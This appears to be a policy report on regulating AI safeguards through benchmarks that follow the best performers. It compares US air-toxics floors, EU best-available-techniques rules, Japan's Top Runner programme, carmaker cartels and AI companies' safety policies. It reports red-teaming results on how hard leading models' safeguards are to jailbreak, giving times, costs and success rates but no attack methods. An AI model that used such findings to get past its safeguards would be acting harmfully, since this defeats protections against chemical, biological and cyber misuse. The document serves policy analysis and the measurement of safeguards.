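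The result depends on the inventor keeping its advantage. Puller also modeled cases where part of each firm's technology leaks to the other. Investment in innovation, on the model's own scale, falls from 0.08 without leakage to 0.04 when 40% leaks and to zero when 80% does. Puller warns that these outcomes are sensitive to the example's formulas and numbers, so the exact figures can't be applied to AI. It is still plausible that leakage weakens the incentive to innovate, because a rule requiring a new method puts rivals at little disadvantage if they can copy it cheaply.

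The outcome also depends on how much the firms' costs differ. In Puller's model, if the weaker firm's costs are somewhat higher, the regulator eases the standard to keep the market competitive, and the stronger firm has little reason to invest more. If the gap is wider, the stronger firm invests heavily, and the regulator sets a much stricter standard that drives the weaker firm out. If the gap is wider still, the regulator prefers not to regulate at all. A European regulator that wants its smaller developers to survive might face the same trade-off between strictness and competition over an expensive safeguard.

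A company's commercial interest can favour a strict rule. DuPont had invested more than $400 million in substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while smaller producers had fallen far behind. It supported the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs, and some analysts thought it hoped to win back market share. The public got a faster phase-out whatever DuPont's motive.

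In 1991, the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, but did not mention that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with critical parts of the patent. Courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

Companies can raise a standard through what they choose to tell the regulator. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, describes how firms supply scientific information strategically to obtain stricter rules on their own products. A developer with a patented filter might do the same at the AI Office. Even if its evidence were accurate, the regulator would still need to ask whether another method works just as well and who would collect the licensing fees.

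Hidden knowledge now has the opposite effect to the one in the ratchet model. Firm C wants the regulator to know that blocking 99.9% is possible but doesn't want A and B to know how, so it would advertise its catch rate and keep the method secret. C welcomes high costs as long as they fall harder on the others. The strategy is more attractive when there are few firms, because a large share of the customers A loses will go to C.

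Theory does not settle whether the leading AI developer will hide a better safeguard or promote it. The leader has reason to promote a cheap method that rivals cannot copy. If the safeguard is expensive for everyone, or rivals can copy it within weeks, the leader has more reason to keep quiet. The firms may also agree that none of them will be the first to adopt a better safeguard.

### Carmakers that agreed to hold back

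In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four big American carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment. In 1955 they had signed an agreement to share patents on this equipment without royalties. According to the complaint, they also agreed that no company would announce or install a device before the others.

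California's law at the time resembled a moving standard, because exhaust controls became compulsory once the state had certified at least two workable devices. The carmakers had told the state that they could not fit them before the 1967 model year. In June 1964 California certified four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet that date with their own equipment.

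The case never went to trial. The companies settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The decree prohibited them from conspiring to delay pollution controls, restricted their exchange of confidential technical information and made them license existing patents without royalties. The allegations were therefore never proven in court, but the 1964 episode shows why it matters that people outside the benchmark group can move a standard. As long as only the carmakers' own devices counted, their joint delay kept the requirement down.

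On 8 July 2021 the European Commission reached formal findings in a similar case involving Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. The companies had held regular technical meetings on cleaning diesel exhaust. Their systems injected a liquid called AdBlue to neutralise nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank lets a car use more AdBlue and clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it takes up space and costs money. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. They also exchanged commercially sensitive information.

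The companies had technology that could clean emissions better than EU law required. The European Commission found that they had illegally restricted technical development by avoiding competition on that extra performance. It was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel.

| Company | Fine | Reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen group | About €502 million | Reduced for cooperation and for settling |
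| BMW | About €373 million | Reduced for settling |
| Daimler | None | Revealed the cartel and avoided about €727 million |

All three acknowledged their part in the cartel. The Commission also lowered the fines because this type of case was new, so later offenders can hardly expect the same reduction.

In the three-firm model, this corresponds to B and C relaxing to the requirement, except that they agree to do so. C can decide alone that 94.7% is enough without breaking competition law, but if B and C agree on it, they have probably formed a cartel, even though every filter still meets the safety rules. Such an agreement also does more damage when the benchmark follows practice. The carmakers' agreement deprived buyers of cleaner cars but left the legal limit unchanged, whereas one among AI developers could hold down their safeguards and therefore the level the law requires next year.

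### How much may AI companies tell one another?

A common standard requires firms to share some information, because Firm A cannot adopt Firm C's filter if it has never heard of it. Engineers ordinarily share this knowledge at regular meetings, but the European carmakers also formed their cartel at such meetings.

No competition authority seems to have ruled on safety cooperation between AI companies, so the companies' lawyers have to argue from related fields. In July 2024 the European Commission, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the two American antitrust agencies issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. They warned that large firms might use partnerships and investments to absorb or steer potential rivals, and they offered no exemption for cooperation on safety.

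Cybersecurity is the most encouraging precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical and contains little about prices or business plans. Information about a new jailbreak is much like this. If C tells A and B about a prompt that defeats all three firms' filters, each can repair its own product without learning what the others intend to charge or build.

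The European Commission also told the carmakers that they had been free to standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a format for reporting attacks or build a common test set. They should be much more careful about telling one another what catch rate they plan for next year, how much delay they will accept for a better filter, or when they will install that filter. An agreement to install it on the same day would closely resemble the conduct alleged in 1969.

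Competitors take less risk under competition law when they agree on a minimum standard than when they agree on a limit. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a joint sustainability standard is unlikely to raise concerns if it meets certain conditions. Any interested competitor must be able to take part in setting the standard, participants may exchange only the sensitive information they need, and each must remain free to apply a higher standard. The guidelines were not written for AI filters, but the last condition is a good test of any safety pact. An agreement to block at least 95% meets it because C can still block 99%, while an agreement that 95% is enough would encourage C to stop there.

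A minimum standard can still create antitrust problems if it raises prices or shuts out small developers, even if its purpose is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. US courts could likewise reject a pact among AI companies to delay new models until their safeguards improve, even if the companies are sincere, unless a statute allowed it.

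Meeting in front of a regulator reduces companies' risk of breaching EU competition law but does not remove it, because the law excuses conduct that legislation requires but not conduct that an official merely encourages. The register that Eder and colleagues propose would make such meetings unnecessary, because companies could learn about better safeguards from the AI Office without learning one another's plans.

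Joint research is another option, and Puller argues that it need not suppress innovation as long as members can also do their own research. When the big carmakers and oil refiners set up a joint project on cleaner petrol in 1989, Unocal and ARCO continued their own programmes. A member that can get ahead of the others has a reason to keep working, and the others know it. If all research goes through the joint project, members can slow down together.

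None of these arrangements solves the leakage problem in Puller's model. A developer that shares its best filter helps raise the benchmark this year but gives up part of the advantage that might have paid for the next filter. Puller suggests that funding research in the public interest may be justified where firms have reason to suppress innovation. A university that publishes a better filter loses no customers to the companies that copy it, and it doesn't have to meet any stricter standard that results.

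## What happened when environmental rules followed the best performers?

Since the 1990s, environmental regulators have turned the performance of leading factories and products into numerical limits for everyone else. The United States uses a formula for toxic air pollution, the European Union negotiates limits for heavy industry, and Japan starts from the most efficient appliance or car on sale. In each case a public body sets a number and a date, which nobody yet does for AI safeguards.

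### The American formula

Between 1970 and 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set a safe limit for each toxic air pollutant based on its health risk. In that time it listed eight pollutants and finished standards for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026) in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act*. Congress then listed 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to start from what the cleanest plants already achieved. Under the resulting rules, plants must generally be "at least as clean as their peers", according to the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that reviews them.

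Section 112(d) of the Clean Air Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), sets two minimum levels, called floors. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. Existing plants must match the average of the best-performing 12% for which EPA has data, or of the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants. EPA does not consider cost in setting either floor. It then considers whether plants could achieve a stricter limit, taking cost into account. Smaller emitters usually face a looser standard with no floor.

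Suppose 50 plants make the same product, so the best 12% are six plants. These six emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 grams of a toxic metal per tonne of product. Another 24 plants emit between 12 and 25 grams, and the last 20 emit more than 25. The limit for a new plant is 2 grams, which matches the best plant. The limit for existing plants is the average of the best six, 30 ÷ 6 = 5 grams. Only four of the 50 plants already meet it, and the plants that have to improve include two of the six that set the floor.

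The statute excludes from the average any plant that first reached the lowest achievable emission rate within 18 months before EPA proposes the standard or 30 months before it issues the final one, whichever is later. If the 2-gram plant did so last year, the next-cleanest plant, at 12 grams, replaces it in the average, and the floor for existing plants rises to 6.7 grams. A company that cleans up one plant therefore does not immediately tighten the limit for its others, which reduces the ratchet effect.

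### What does "achieved" mean?

EPA tried several times to set floors that every plant could reach. In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit reviewed EPA's limits for incinerators and kilns that burn hazardous waste. EPA had identified the main control technology used by the best 12% of plants, added every other plant that used the technology properly, and set the floor at the worst emissions in this group. In the invented industry, suppose the leaders use fabric filters and the dirtiest plant with a well-run fabric filter emits 25 grams. The floor would be 25 grams instead of 5, and only 20 plants would have to improve instead of 46.

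The judges rejected this method because Congress required the floor to reflect what the best plants did achieve, not what plants could achieve. Two plants with the same type of device can perform very differently because one trains its operators better, burns cleaner waste or has a newer version of the device. EPA's own documents showed dioxin emissions ranging from 0.005 to 38.5 nanograms per cubic metre among plants with the same kind of control. A rule for AI that only required companies to have an input filter would similarly fail to account for how well the filter works.

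The court did allow a floor to reflect how the best plants perform under the worst reasonably foreseeable conditions. It also allowed EPA to use results from compliance tests in which operators deliberately added metals and chlorine to the waste.

EPA lost again six years later in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), a case about brick and ceramics kilns. EPA had first proposed a floor for large brick kilns based on the best controls in use. Manufacturers objected that some sites had no sewer for the wastewater from wet scrubbers and that other devices would disrupt production. EPA then dropped those devices from its ranking, which left a less effective technology at the top. The judges held that EPA could not redefine "best performing" to mean a level that everyone could reach.

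EPA also wanted to ignore kilns that were clean only because they were near cleaner clay. The court held that a low emission level counts whether or not the operator intended it. For some ceramics kilns, EPA had set no emission limit and required only clean-burning fuel, which the kilns already used, so the rule would not have reduced emissions. The court struck down all the brick and ceramics standards.

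This reading can be hard on individual plants. Judge Williams agreed with the decision but pointed out the paradox that the floor, because it ignores cost, can be stricter for some plants than the "achievable" level, which Congress expected to go beyond the floor. In *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Brown saw much merit in separating the effects of control technology and raw materials, since a cement kiln beside a clean quarry may have low emissions without any special effort.

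Williams suggested placing plants with different circumstances in separate subcategories. Subcategories can be fair, but they also give industry something to lobby for. If EPA split the 50 invented plants into two groups of 25, with the six cleanest in one group, the best-five rule would set a floor of 4 grams for that group and at least 12 for the other. AI companies could ask for their own subcategories by arguing that their users or models are unlike anyone else's.

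### Reviews that came late

EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary" in light of new practices and technologies. In *National Association for Surface Finishing v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), environmental groups argued that a revision also required a new floor. The D.C. Circuit, following its earlier decisions, held that EPA did not have to recalculate the floor. In the invented industry, once every plant meets the 5-gram limit, the six cleanest emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so a new floor would be their average, 4 grams. The next would be 3.5, and later floors would keep approaching 2 even if nobody invented anything. Under the court's ruling, the limit stays at 5 unless EPA finds a reason to lower it, and EPA may consider cost when it decides.

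Reviews have sometimes led to much stricter rules. In 2012, EPA revised its 1995 limits for lead smelters and cut allowable emissions by 90% (*Assoc. of Battery Recyclers v. EPA*, 2013). For chrome plating, the subject of the surface-finishing case, EPA proposed in 2010 to keep the existing limits, but tightened them in 2012 after receiving better data from the industry. It also phased out a toxic chemical that platers used to suppress fumes. Few companies had switched to alternatives, but plants in Minnesota had shown that the alternatives worked. A review can also leave the rules unchanged, as it did for makers of synthetic organic chemicals. Environmental groups challenged that outcome, but the court rejected their challenge in a case decided by Judge Silberman (2008).

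More often, the review was late. *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2022) found that reviews were overdue for 93 of 169 industrial categories as of November 2021. Of these reviews, 42 were at least five years late, and EPA had not started 65. A first review, which also examines the remaining risk to health, takes EPA about three to six years. About 50 staff worked on the programme, and its budget fell from $6.7 million to $3.6 million in a year.

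The eight-year deadline for reviews worked mainly where somebody sued. EPA completed first reviews for 55 categories between 2015 and November 2021, all but one of them under a court order or court-enforced settlement.

The legal disputes over floors also caused delays. After the 2007 decision, EPA did not issue new brick and ceramics standards until October 2015, and the D.C. Circuit (2018) sent that rule back for more work. EPA first issued standards for cement plants in 1999. The court returned parts of them in December 2000, partly because they lacked floors for mercury and hydrogen chloride, according to EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants From the Portland Cement Manufacturing* rule. In 2013 EPA postponed the compliance date for limits on these and other pollutants by two years, to September 2015. The environmental group Sierra Club challenged the postponement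 in its *Motion for Stay Pending Judicial Review or for Expedited Review* (2013). The court's strict reading produced stronger limits, but communities near the kilns waited years for them because EPA repeatedly tried to avoid that reading.

The standards can also become weaker. In 2024 EPA required plants that emit any of seven especially persistent pollutants to keep meeting the stricter standards even if their emissions fell below the threshold for a large source. Congress repealed this rule in 2025. Supporters of the repeal said that it would reward plants for reducing emissions, while opponents feared that plants would let their emissions rise again. In 2026 EPA repealed a 2024 rule that had tightened limits for certain coal-fired power plants, the Congressional Research Service reports. In *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, Buckley (2026), a former government lawyer who defended EPA's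 rules in court, sees executive overreach in the recent rollbacks. A formula based on the best plants gives a government no reason to weaken a standard, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

It is hard to tell how much the floors reduced air pollution. EPA has reported that national emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 68% between 1990 and 2014, but this total includes cars and trucks, which other rules cover. Some factories also closed or changed fuels for commercial reasons. The 90% cut for lead smelters was a cut in the legal limit, and actual emissions fell by less if smelters were already well below the old limit. The court cases are good evidence of how the formula changed the legal limits, but much weaker evidence of the effect on pollution.

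### Europe's negotiated ranges

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers roughly 50,000 large installations, including power plants, refineries and big pig farms. They must operate according to *best available techniques*, which the directive defines as the most effective and advanced stage in the development of an industry's methods. A technique is "available" if the industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions. The definition therefore includes cost from the start, unlike the American floor.

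A working group for each industry identifies the best plants by discussion rather than by formula. A bureau in Seville, part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, assembles the group from national officials, industry associations and environmental organisations. The group agrees which pollutants to cover, and plants fill in questionnaires about their emissions, equipment and operating conditions. The bureau then drafts a reference document, collects comments and tries to reach agreement at a final meeting. Members who still disagree can have their views recorded with the supporting evidence. The member states then vote on the binding part, the "conclusions", and the Commission adopts it.

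The conclusions usually give a range of emissions that plants can achieve with the best available techniques. The 2017 conclusions for large combustion plants, for example, set a range of less than 1 to 7 micrograms per cubic metre for yearly average mercury emissions from big existing lignite plants. National or local authorities then write a limit into each plant's permit. They have four years from the publication of the conclusions to update the permits and make sure the plants comply. An authority may allow a higher limit if the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit.

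The mercury range raised the standard considerably, because the directive contained no mercury limit for coal plants. Member states would have struggled to agree on one without measurements showing that plants already operated at those levels. But authorities could comply by setting every permit at 7 micrograms, and the Commission found that they mostly chose the lenient end of the ranges. With a permit set at 7, a lignite plant emitting 6 micrograms had no legal reason to improve, even if a similar plant emitted 1.

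The process is also slow. The working group began reviewing the 2006 reference document for large combustion plants in 2011, the Commission published the conclusions in August 2017, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. By then, the standard was based largely on measurements from about a decade earlier.

Industry's influence is harder to measure. In 2015 Greenpeace counted 352 members of the working group for large combustion plants and found that 183 worked for affected companies or their lobby groups. Greenpeace was campaigning for stricter limits, and the directive requires the Commission to involve industry, so the number alone does not prove that companies weakened the limits. Companies would have an advantage even with fewer seats, because they supply most of the data and know best why a plant performed well or badly.

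Poland challenged the 2017 conclusions before the EU's General Court in case T-699/17. It had asked for member states to vote under older rules, which any of them could request until 31 March 2017, but the Commission held the vote in late April under the new rules. On 27 January 2021 the court held that making the request by the deadline was enough and annulled the conclusions. It did not decide whether the emission levels were right, and it kept the conclusions in force for up to a year so that the Commission could repeat the procedure, which led to replacement conclusions that November. Power companies gained little from the ruling, but it shows that even a technically sound standard can be annulled because of how officials adopted it. A binding official register of AI safeguards would also need a legally sound procedure.

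A 2024 revision of the directive addressed several of these problems. Authorities must now consider the whole range and set the strictest limit a plant can achieve with the best available techniques. A plant that adopts an emerging technique to reach better levels can get six years to comply instead of four, a reward for leaders that AI safety rules mostly lack. A new centre looks for promising techniques, and participants who have signed a non-disclosure agreement can receive confidential data. Member states had until July 2026 to put the revision into national law, so it is too early to know whether permits have become stricter.

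Industrial air pollution in the EU has fallen a great deal, but coal plants also closed, carbon prices rose and the financial crisis reduced production. A 2019 study by the European Environment Agency separated some of these causes for large combustion plants between 2004 and 2015. It attributed most of the reduction to lower emissions per unit of fuel, and less to changes in the amount and type of fuel. Better pollution controls therefore probably mattered, but the study does not isolate the effect of best available techniques, because the same plants also had to meet fixed EU limits and the 2017 conclusions came after the period studied.

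### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan amended its energy conservation law in 1998 and started the Top Runner programme in 1999. For each type of product, the economy ministry and its advisers find the most efficient model on the market, consider how much the technology is likely to improve, and set a target that manufacturers must meet about three to ten years later. The programme began with about ten types of product, including cars, air conditioners and televisions, and now covers about thirty.

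The target applies to the sales-weighted average of a company's products in each category. If the target for a refrigerator is 300 kilowatt-hours a year, a company can sell 1,000 units that use 350 as long as it sells another 1,000 that use 250. This makes the programme easier to accept than a ban on everything below the best model. If a company misses its target, the ministry can advise it to improve, publish its name if it doesn't, and then order it to comply. The fines are small, but manufacturers of household brands have good reason to avoid the publicity.

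The ministry's figures for the first round show that manufacturers beat the expected improvement in every category below.

| Product | Period (fiscal years) | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Televisions with picture tubes | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Computers | 1997–2005 | 83.0% | 99.1% |

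(For air conditioners, the percentage is the rise in cooling and heating per unit of electricity. For the other products, it is the fall in energy use, which for computers means energy per unit of computing performance.)

The programme can't be credited with all of these gains. Computers' energy use per unit of performance fell to less than a hundredth of its starting level in eight years, but chips were improving very quickly all over the world at the time, and most of that fall would have happened without a Japanese efficiency target. The air conditioner results are better evidence of the programme's effect, because the improvement was large and ended up very close to the target. Even so, the ministry compared products before and after the rule, and there was no similar group of Japanese products outside the programme to compare them with.

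The large margins for refrigerators and computers also suggest that some targets were too easy. Manufacturers take part in the discussions that set them, and the ministry can leave out a product whose technology is too expensive or unusual to serve as a model for the rest. It left out hybrids, the most efficient cars on sale, when it set the car targets for 2015. Once a company has met its target, the programme requires nothing more until the ministry sets a new one.

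The refrigerator figures are also weak because part of the measured gain came from designs that did well under test conditions. By the mid-2000s, refrigerators were using much more electricity in people's kitchens than in the official test, and Japan revised the test in 2006. AI developers could similarly improve a filter's test results by tuning it to a known set of attacks.

There is better evidence of one unintended effect. Japan set fuel economy targets that became easier in steps as a car's weight increased, so a manufacturer could help a car comply by making it slightly heavier. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee's *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) found that car models bunched just above the weights where the targets changed, and that the bunching moved when the government moved the steps. It estimated that about 10% of models had gained weight because of the policy,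 by 110 kilograms on average. General technical progress would not produce that pattern, so the rule itself caused it. If an AI law set easier tests for some types of model, developers would have a similar reason to make their models qualify as those types.

### Which of these conditions exist for AI safeguards?

All three systems depend on a measurable output. Chrome platers could even comply by measuring the surface tension of their chemical baths, because EPA had established a direct link between surface tension and emissions. An AI filter's catch rate is as easy to calculate, but its link to real harm is much looser because attackers adapt. Regulators could still rank filters usefully by testing them on the same secret, regularly renewed set of attacks, but they could not assume that a filter that caught 99% of the test attacks would catch 99% of real ones.

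The American formula also depends on having many plants. With the 5 to 15 providers that the EU Code's drafters expected, the rule for small industries would apply, and the floor would be the average of the best five. If there were only five providers, that would be the average of all of them. If there were ten, it would be the average of the better half, and each of those companies' results would make up a fifth of it. Holding back and collusion, the problems familiar from yardstick competition and the carmakers' cases, would be much easier than among 500 brick kilns.

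Disclosed data is the condition the EU could meet soonest. The AI Office can already demand test results, and the 2024 revision of the industrial directive shows how outsiders might examine confidential information without publishing it. But there is no common test, and without one, reported catch rates could not be compared, just as emissions figures could not be if every plant had designed its own instrument.

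Timing would be a greater problem for AI than for factories. A kiln lasts for decades, so an eight-year-old limit may still be useful, whereas an AI filter can be obsolete within months. A regulator would need to repeat the comparison at least yearly, and the AI Office's evaluation unit started with fewer people than the EPA programme that fell behind on air toxics. American environmental groups could sue EPA when it missed a review deadline, but the AI Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to decide what the state of the art is.

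## Have AI companies raised the benchmark for safeguards so far?

The best-protected AI models have become much harder to misuse since 2024, while some rival models still have safeguards that are easy to bypass. Leading developers also publish far more about their safeguards than they did in early 2023. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted safety policies that allow their precautions to depend partly on what competitors do.

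### Policies, filters and outside testers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, counts twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

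That is a real change in practice, but the number of policies is not much evidence of how good the safeguards are. It is also becoming weaker evidence of what companies do voluntarily, because California now requires the largest developers to publish a policy and New York soon will.

Several companies have also added layers of protection against biological misuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) credits new safety training at OpenAI, real-time filters at Anthropic and faster repair of *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that work across many kinds of dangerous request. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the general approach defence in depth. Developers combine safeguards in training, at release and afterwards, so an attacker who gets past one still has to defeat the others.

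Outside testing of AI models hardly existed in early 2023. UK AISI began evaluating models that November and had studied more than 30 advanced systems within about two years. Private evaluators also work with developers, but one of them, Apollo Research (2026), notes that several companies gave outsiders access before release voluntarily. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and soaring computing costs are straining testers just as models' abilities become harder to measure. More organisations may therefore be testing models than in 2023 without testing each one more thoroughly.

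### How much harder are the safeguards to defeat?

UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than 7 hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long. At the time of the report, however, the experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

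The 40-fold rise is also the most favourable comparison, because it concerns biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. UK AISI found much less progress in other areas and at some other companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work its developer had put into them.

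FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found a similar gap in July 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The accompanying press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls this a hundredfold gap.

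Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has more recent figures. It reports the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

| Source | Systems or date | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Two systems, 2024–2025 | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak, biology | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours |
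| *International AI Safety Report* | November 2025 | Success of skilled attackers given 10 attempts | About half |
| FAR.AI | Four models, July 2026 | Cost of a reliable jailbreak | Two held, two broke for under $300 |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026 | Chance of a break in one attempt | 5.7% chemical, 6.2% biological |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Chance of a break in one attempt | 1.4% chemical |

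These results do not form a single trend, because hours, dollars and success rates measure different things. The single-attempt figures also understate the risk, because few serious attackers would stop after one try. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 6.2% chance of success on each would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. With a 1.4% chance on each, the figure would be 13%. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be higher if the attacker learns from failures, or lower if the attacker repeats them.

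For a moving standard, the gap between companies matters as much as the leaders' progress. Google and xAI, which make Gemini and Grok, both signed the Code's safety chapter, yet FAR.AI's test shows that signatories can hold very different views of what is "sufficiently robust". The test does not establish that either company breached the chapter, because the Code requires a safeguard to be appropriate for the particular model, and a developer may protect a less dangerous model less heavily.

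### Can one company pull the others up?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks one AI company can lead others to improve their safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company publishes its safety methods, shows that responsible practices are workable and attracts people who care about them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

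This would reward companies for exceeding the benchmark, which AI safety clauses do not do. However, the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and "more interested" could mean anything from a meeting to a new safeguard. FAR.AI's results suggest that the effect is uneven. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and his essay proposes legislation on risk assessment, audits, outside evaluators inside companies and the pace of development. Much of that legislation would be unnecessary if market pressure were enough.

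The law may already be leading some companies to strengthen their safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, reports that the company now begins a proportionate assessment of some risks before they become critical and has raised its security standard for misuse. The new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These closely match the attackers that the Code requires providers to withstand, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start that August, though the company may have had other reasons for the change.

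FAR.AI published its leaderboard with a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", built entirely from defences that leading developers already use in their products, so a company that falls short would struggle to call them impractical. Like the American floors for air pollution, the standard could bring Grok's safeguards up to the level of Claude's, but it gives Anthropic no new target.

### What Anthropic changed

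Anthropic used to tie a model's release directly to its safeguards. Under the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, or if the company had implemented the stronger safeguards required above them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

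Anthropic's reason is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one company pauses development to improve its safeguards while the rest carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

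Marginal-risk clauses may be a poor remedy even if the danger is real. Every developer can make the same argument at the same time by pointing to the others, and a promise that holds only while rivals behave well gives those rivals less reason to behave well. The AI Office had the same worry when it advised signatories in July to keep these clauses for exceptional circumstances.

Anthropic has made it harder for itself to rely on arguments about marginal risk. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also compare its safeguards with competitors' and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

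An appendix sets out three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| It is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
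| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument | To "meet or exceed" their overall reduction of risk, delaying if needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, though "we will not necessarily delay" |

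The promise about better safeguards is a moving standard that a company has imposed on itself. It is narrower than the Code's because it applies only to safeguards that a competitor has already implemented. The university's filter from the earlier example would not trigger the promise until a competitor implemented it.

These situations may soon arise. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. If Anthropic will "imminently" have a highly capable model, the promise about being ahead could apply, but only with clear evidence that nobody else is close. The promise about careful competitors requires strong evidence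 about every relevant rival, and a model that can be broken for under $300 would be poor evidence of care. Anthropic could therefore end up in the large gap between the two situations, where it has promised to consider pausing but not to pause.

Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its policy, according to the change log. In October 2024 it lengthened one interval for comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its main security standard covers, arguing that they added little to the relevant risks. Two months later the Code required security goals that cover insiders, so a signatory may owe more protection under the Code than under its own policy. Anthropic tightened the policy in 2026. Since April the trust has been able to demand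 an outside review of a risk report, and since July the company has had to disclose when it removes material from the public version.

One of the commitments that remain after the rewrite does not allow safeguards to weaken. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises filters "at least as robust" as its original ones and equally or more robust measures over time.

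### OpenAI's clause

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

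Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary. The conditions are better than none, especially the public acknowledgement, which would let regulators and journalists see the change. The test of overall risk is weaker than it looks. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no working filter, attackers will use that model. OpenAI could then weaken its own filter and argue, perhaps correctly, that overall risk had barely changed. Each additional unprotected model makes it easier for the next company to argue the same.

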